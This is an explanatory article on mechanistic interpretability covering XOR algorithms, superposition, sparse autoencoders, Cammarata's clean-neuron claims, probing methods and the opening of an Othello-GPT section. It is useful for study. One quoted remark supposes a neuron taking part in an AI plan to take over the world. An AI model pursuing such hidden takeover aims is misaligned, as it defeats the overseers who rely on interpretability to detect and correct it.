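# Inferring what a neural network computes from activations, probes and circuits

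## What does it mean to say what a network computes?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the network until its outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

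Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The paper also repeats a common comparison in the field, to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The comparison is apt especially because anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, just as they could read every byte of a program, but has to infer what the numbers mean.

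### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of the numbers it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The simplest rule is a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use rules with graded outputs, such as one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative sums with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. A neuron's activation is the value it takes while the network processes a particular input, and it changes from input to input.

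Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A plain stack of layers like this is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Most current language models are transformers, which have a more elaborate design. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position then has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, but it carries information from earlier layers to later ones. At the end, an "unembedding" step converts the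 stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

MLP layers alternate with attention layers. MLP layers consist of neurons and process one token position at a time. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, computes a short list of numbers from each of their residual streams, takes the weighted sum of these lists, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the current token's stream. The weights determine which tokens a head draws on but not what information it moves from them, and Elhage and colleagues analyse the two separately.

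Their figures give a sense of scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. In large models the residual stream can have tens of thousands of numbers per token, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have contributed to the stream as it has numbers. The individual numbers also have no special role, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically.

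### Function, algorithm, implementation

Suppose someone reports that a small network computes exclusive-or (XOR), the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They may mean only that the network's outputs are correct, which is a claim about the function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. They may also mean that the network follows a certain series of steps, which is a claim about the algorithm. If they also assign each step to particular neurons, they are making a claim about implementation. People often move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but evidence for a claim about function may not settle the other two.

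The division comes from the study of the brain. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, argued in the 1970s that the nervous system needs to be described at four "nearly independent" levels. David Marr's later and better-known version has three levels, the computational, the algorithmic and the implementational. His usual example was a cash register, which computes addition. It may add decimal digits, carrying from column to column, or add in binary, and either procedure can run on gears or on transistors. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recasts the same levels as three questions about both brains and transformers: what the system's function is, what series of computations could achieve it, and what the neural substrate of that algorithm is.

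Writers on AI define the top level differently. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) takes it to be the training objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reviews other work that applies all three levels to the learning process, so that the "algorithm" is the one that trains the network. Neither approach quite describes the function that the trained network computes, and nor does the task that a user has in mind. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Knowing the training objective helps to predict this difference, but "it counts letters" would be a false description of the function,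 and so a poor starting point for finding the algorithm.

Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected. His collaborator Poggio came to think the connections needed renewed emphasis, and in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) he called for theories of the brain that make testable predictions at several levels at once. Mechanistic interpretability has a similar aim. In this field, a mechanism is the causal process inside the network that produces a behaviour, so describing one makes a claim about both algorithm and implementation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require an explanation to give both the "what", an algorithm, and the "where", its location in the network.

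### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

XOR is small enough to show the gap between function and algorithm in full. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Call this the not-both algorithm. Its intermediate values are as follows.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
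| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Another way is to check whether a is on alone or b is on alone:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Call this the one-alone algorithm.

| a | b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms have identical output columns. The four rows cover every combination of zeros and ones, so an observer who has tested them all knows the function completely but still has no reason to prefer either algorithm. The algorithms differ in the middle columns. When both inputs are 1, the not-both algorithm has two intermediate values of 1, while the one-alone algorithm has two zeros, as it does when both inputs are 0.

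Both algorithms fit into a network of threshold neurons, with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. For not-both, each hidden neuron has a weight of 1 on a and 1 on b. A bias of −0.5 makes the first neuron compute OR, and a bias of −1.5 makes the second compute AND. The output neuron has a weight of 1 on the first, a weight of −1 on the second, and a bias of −0.5. For one-alone, the first hidden neuron has weights of 1 on a and −1 on b, and the second has weights of −1 on a and 1 on b. The output neuron has a weight of 1 on each hidden neuron, and every bias is −0.5. The two networks have the same wiring diagram and differ only in the values of their nine weights and biases. Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their connections, would change the implementation but not the algorithm.

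Nor do these two exhaust the possibilities. Méloux and colleagues, who use XOR as their test case, counted 56 distinct formulas for it from AND, OR and NOT with operations nested at most three deep. (How many of them can fit one and the same trained network is a question for a later section.)

### Why the view stays partial when every weight is known

A patient reader can work out the algorithm from the weights when they are nine hand-picked numbers. This is much harder for a trained network. Its weights are arbitrary-looking decimals, billions of them in a language model, and the effect of any one on a given run depends on thousands of others. In practice, researchers run the network and observe it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the usual methods all need activations from such runs, access to internal states, or both, and compares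 working from the weights alone to reading a program instead of observing a computation.

Observing a network's behavior requires choosing which inputs to test. XOR has only four, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 different ten-token texts, so any study covers only a tiny fraction of them. Even the small XOR networks accept any numbers as inputs, not just 0 and 1. When both inputs are 0.5, the not-both network above outputs 1 and the one-alone network outputs 0, a difference that tests using only zeros and ones would miss. Any claim about a network's function therefore applies to a particular range of inputs, whether or not that range is stated.

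Researchers also choose which parts of a network to study, by picking a behaviour and looking for the neurons and attention heads that matter to it. They assume that a small subset of the network produces the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues list this assumption among the field's foundations. It has some support from studies in which engineers delete many of a network's connections and find that it performs about as well, but these studies don't show that the deleted connections do nothing on other inputs.

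An explanation of a network also has to leave things out. The full list of weights describes the network exactly, but it is useless as an explanation because nobody can reason with it. An explanation in terms of logic gates treats activations of 0.93 and 1.08 as the same value, "true". Méloux and colleagues require this kind of translation from activations to logical values to be consistent. Running the network forward one step and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then applying the algorithm's step. A translation can meet this requirement and still discard most of the information in the activations.

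Neuroscientists have less access to the system they study than interpretability researchers do. *Understanding Foundation Models* (2024) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and up to 100 trillion connections, and at any moment most of those neurons go unrecorded. An interpretability researcher can record every unit, repeat the same input exactly, change a single number and run the network again, which Sharkey and colleagues call "simply not possible in biological systems". But recording every unit is not enough to understand the network. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), both fields still face the problem of understanding a system with millions or billions of units, built for performance rather than transparency, that repeatedly transforms its inputs in baffling ways.

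### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a word is plural. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the word hard to define and considered three working definitions without settling on one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka restrict it to properties that people can interpret. The wider definition used here also covers properties nobody has a name for, which a network may well represent. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. When several features are present at once, their patterns add up.

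A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Each hidden neuron in the not-both network has one clear meaning, but Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in many features. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, the features interfere with each other. If five directions are spread evenly over a plane, for example, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours, and a fully active feature registers at about 0.31 on the features either side of it. If most features are absent most of the time, these false signals seldom add up, and the network can filter them out. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained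 on artificial data, but researchers dispute how far it holds in large ones.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they think apply to engines, software and neural networks alike. The researcher first decomposes the network into simpler parts. Neurons, heads and layers are the obvious candidates, but polysemantic neurons are one reason to doubt that they are the right parts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces how that doubt led researchers to look for other units of explanation. The researcher then describes the parts by forming a hypothesis about what each one does and how they interact. Ideally, the hypothesis covers both what activates a part and what effects its activation has. Finally, the researcher validates the hypothesis by testing whether it makes good predictions about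 the network. Sharkey and colleagues regret that the field has often skipped this last step and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

In the XOR network, a researcher might pick out the two hidden neurons as the parts, see that one is active whenever either input is on and the other only when both are, and describe them as OR and AND. From this description, the researcher can predict that forcing the AND neuron to 0 when both inputs are on should change the output from 0 to 1. If the output stays at 0, either the description is wrong or the researcher chose the wrong parts, and has to go back to an earlier step.

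## What do sampled activations show about a network's parts?

Researchers usually study what a neuron does by recording when it is active. They run a large set of texts or images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each one, and examine the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations. Whatever those inputs have in common becomes a first description of the neuron. The researchers should then test whether someone who has read only the description can predict which new inputs will strongly activate the neuron.

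Language models can both describe what a neuron responds to and test that description. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages marked with the activations of a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and asked it for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the team scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values.

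A high score supports a claim about when the neuron is active, but people usually mean more than that when they say a neuron stands for something. Under the stricter standard in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is large wherever the word appears, stays close to zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher changes it. Sampled activations can't establish the effect on the output, which requires an experiment on the network. They are also weaker evidence than they seem that the activation stays close to zero elsewhere, since a list of the top twenty inputs leaves out all the others.

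### What a sample misses

Suppose a neuron responds to a kind of input that makes up a fraction p of all inputs. The probability that a random sample of n inputs contains none of that kind is

(1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and n is a million, this comes to about 0.37, so a researcher who checks a million inputs has a 37% chance of missing the trigger entirely. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes three million inputs, or three billion for a one-in-a-billion trigger. Even if the sample includes the rare input, it won't reach the top of the list if it activates the neuron less than the common inputs do.

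The formula also assumes that the researcher samples at random from all the inputs that matter. Real datasets contain only particular kinds of text, and if a dataset has no inputs of the relevant kind, a larger sample from it won't help. For example, the not-both network for XOR has one hidden neuron for OR and another for AND. If the dataset never has both inputs on, the OR neuron gives the same values as XOR, so the researcher would describe it as detecting that exactly one input is on. New samples from the same source would always fit that description. The AND neuron would never be active and would look useless.

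*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documents this problem in a real language model. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences were about historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. On sentences from online novels, they described people taking hold of things, such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. A description of the neuron based on any one of these datasets would not have fit the other two.

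Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's list or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random draws, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets taken from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the layer's 768 numbers.

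Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that an arbitrary direction can look meaningful because of the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which dataset it came from. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. The researchers also tracked how often particular words appeared as activation rose. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

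These "neurons" are the coordinates of BERT's final representation of a sentence. Like the coordinates of a residual stream, they have no special role, so it's not very surprising that random directions did just as well. The hidden neurons of an MLP layer are more plausibly natural units. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, so rotating them, unlike rotating the stream, would change the computation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that this nonlinearity concentrates meaning in individual neurons somewhat, but not enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons.

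Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by using the Pile, a large dataset made up of many smaller ones. The inputs that most strongly activated each neuron came from at least two of these smaller datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

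### Separating mixed activations with sparse autoencoders

More data may not help when a neuron really responds to several things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. If superposition is the cause, researchers need to find and describe directions that span several neurons, rather than individual neurons.

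Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for this. An SAE is a second model that learns to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It takes in the list of activations x that a layer produces on one input, and computes a longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned biases, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. A dictionary entry can thus be absent or present to some degree, but never negative. The developers of *BehaviorBox* (2025), who use an SAE to compare language models, chose ReLU for this reason, because they wanted features that only add up. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

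x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the numbers in f determine how much of each direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the activation. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of f to zero. The researcher sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity by choosing λ. For example, if a single dictionary entry has to rebuild an activation of size 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the entry's value is 0.95 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Researchers usually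 also fix the length of each column of D. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

After training, the researcher treats each dictionary entry much like a neuron, collecting the inputs on which its value in f is highest and writing a description. The sampling problems are the same as before, and the penalty adds a new one because it also affects which features the SAE finds.

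In the not-both network for XOR, the hidden activations for OR and AND are (0, 0) when both inputs are off, (1, 0) when one is on and (1, 1) when both are on. An SAE with two dictionary entries of length 1 and no biases could copy the neurons, using one entry for OR and one for AND, and (1, 1) would then add 2 to the sum in the penalty. But an entry that points diagonally between the two can rebuild (1, 1) on its own with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The loss therefore favours a dictionary whose entries mean "exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on". These descriptions would predict the entries' values perfectly, yet neither hidden neuron detects that exactly one input is on. A researcher who took the dictionary entries for the network's own parts would conclude that the hidden layer had already computed XOR.

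More data would not change this, because in this network AND is never active without OR. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data and no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The same arithmetic helps explain feature splitting, in which a broad feature breaks into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Suppose a network represents a red car by adding perpendicular "car" and "red" directions. A small dictionary may have an entry for each direction. A larger one has room for an extra entry for red cars, which lowers the penalty just as the diagonal entry did. The number of features a layer seems to have and how specific they are therefore depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

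The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, varying only the seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several SAE designs. SAEs trained with a penalty like the one above were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features should be seen as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

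*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar instability in transcoders, which imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with closely matching directions and activations. The remaining features varied across seeds.

### The dispute over readable neurons

If learned dictionaries partly rediscover neurons, researchers may have given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, put forward a much bolder version of the idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 that reached the newspapers. The essay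 questions the best-known evidence for superposition. It argues that most neurons in modern networks have one main job, and that researchers can study them directly without training a second model first. Cammarata had helped to produce the evidence he now rejects, and he had started the OpenAI project on automated descriptions.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated things. He now thinks it detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars,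 which share the V shape.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The worry is reasonable, since a determined reader can usually find some property that two things share. However, the V-shape description is supported by the fact that it explains the pool table, the bullet train and the effect of round shapes as well as the cats and cars it was meant to explain.

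Cammarata offers a different explanation for neurons that still look mixed, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the meanings that share a neuron are related through how it developed, whereas under superposition they can be unrelated. Even so, nobody who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would predict its response to "do it yourself", so a researcher has to find the branches and list them in the neuron's description.

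Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs only because the tools used to study them are poor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Once translated and decoded, these also turned out to be words with "pr".

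The essay also attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's later layers to the model's design. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After he retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Single neurons covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should have mixed unrelated things, but he reports that they didn't. This is probably the essay's best evidence, although it comes from image classifiers and rests on his own judgement of what is interpretable.

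### What the percentages count

The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, and the audit treats the two ends as separate units. Each neuron in this kind of model passes one weighted sum through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

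Readers compared the 90% with the result of OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools, and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of its neurons have one main meaning.

| Audit | Network | What it counts | Share |
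|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Neurons judged interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 sampled neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different question, because the first two rows concern the same network and the margin of error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. The 2023 project scored how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations, while the newer audits test whether the activations have one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts its activations poorly. The Qwen figure also comes from a different network and counts poles instead of neurons. If a neuron had one meaning at its positive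 end and an unrelated one at its negative end, the audit would count it as two poles with one meaning each. Mowshowitz thinks the work is good but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations an audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In smaller sets of neurons that he has examined more closely, considering only strong activations, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

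Some early readers took the essay as a breakthrough. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, explored what it would mean if Cammarata were right, while allowing that he may well not be. Specialists were more sceptical. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center's reply that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because a label for nearly every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together, just as a list of every word in a book would leave out its plot. Nanda argues in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks, and that it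 will be hard to guarantee that a description covers every such use. Cammarata acknowledges that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this in October, when no technical paper supported the essay's language-model figures.

### The companion paper

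On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. It claims that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions and that a short description can capture them. This claim is narrower than the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, which the paper does not check directly because it studies a different model.

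To test how many activations matter, the team removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the model. The loss, the usual measure of error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, roughly the highest 3% and the lowest 3%. This supports the old habit of reading the top examples first. But a loss averaged over ordinary text can hide a serious failure on a rare kind of input, so the small rise doesn't show that the weak activations never matter.

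To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive each activation and which later parts use it, rather than relying only on the texts that activate the neuron. They then grouped the activations by these connections into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated to a person can belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects greatly outweighed those of the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also used random directions as a baseline, which is essential given the experience with BERT.

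AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so even a vague description would rule them out. The same score would also mean less in ordinary use, where a neuron may fire rarely. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge wrongly predicts firing in 5% of the rest, there will be about 50 false alarms for every passage where the neuron fires.

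In the more demanding simulation test, the team removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the reversible damage. A description that does this well captures much of what the rest of the network uses from the neuron, not just its subject matter. It still leaves about a quarter of the reversible damage unexplained, and the result covers only strong activations, the range in which neurons are easiest to describe.

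The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the sample. It also shows that even a sample this large can miss the inputs that activate a neuron most.

Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it has a commercial interest in these results. In February 2026 it announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to develop its "core product", according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). No outside replication of either audit was known by November. A separate study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), cites evidence for sparse computation in the same Qwen3.6 model and searches for groups of neurons that work together across tasks.

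The closest thing to a check is work by other authors using other methods. Arora and colleagues had found neurons competitive with SAE features before the essay appeared. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the strongest neuron activations explain most of a model's computation and are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. But it also found many interpretable concepts among the transcoder features that did not match any single neuron, so a researcher who examined neurons one at a time could miss them.

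## What does a successful probe prove?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. Researchers use probes to test whether the activations contain information about a property they chose in advance, rather than starting from a neuron and looking for whatever activates it.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ and adds a constant:

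s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

The probe predicts "yes" if s is above zero. To train it, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activations, and adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the predictions fit the labels. The network's parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. If there are more than two labels, the probe computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities.

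A linear probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property, for inputs of the kind tested. It takes more evidence to show that the network computes the property, or that it uses the property to produce its output, though people often conclude one or the other from high accuracy alone.

### Work done by the probe

Suppose a layer holds only the two inputs of the XOR example, a and b. A linear probe can read a by giving it a weight of 1 and ignoring b, and it can read b in the same way. But it can't read XOR. Its score, w₁a + w₂b + c, would have to be positive when only one input is on, so w₁ + c and w₂ + c would both be above zero, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The score would also have to be zero or less when both inputs are off and when both are on, so c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0. Adding these two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c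 ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

Now give the probe one extra term, the product ab. The formula

a + b − 2ab

equals XOR in all four cases, so the probe's accuracy rises to 100%. The layer is the same as before and still holds only a and b, so the probe itself must be computing XOR.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe's success is therefore informative about the layer only if the probe is too limited to compute the answer itself. This is the main argument for linear probes. But a linear probe can miss a property that the network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't prove that the information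 is absent.

### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

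| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can also memorise most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

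Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The control task may therefore be unnaturally easy, and a probe that only memorises would do best on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't be encoded in the activations. This objection seems partly right to me, because activations that identify a word contain everything needed to look up its tag, which matters for any control task.

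Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work as well as how often it is right. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with more and more data. If there are K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length of the message in bits is

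L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

The sum runs over all the later labels, and p(label) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label. A label predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and one predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe learns it from the early blocks and the message is short. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise, because it then predicts poorly on words it has not yet seen.

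On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Message length ranked the two tasks more sensibly, at 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random tags. One layer up, the gap widened to 96 against 515. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the message. Their measure is better than accuracy at showing how accessible a property is, but a property can be very accessible without affecting the network's output.

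### The board inside Othello-GPT

The standard example of a surprising probe result comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

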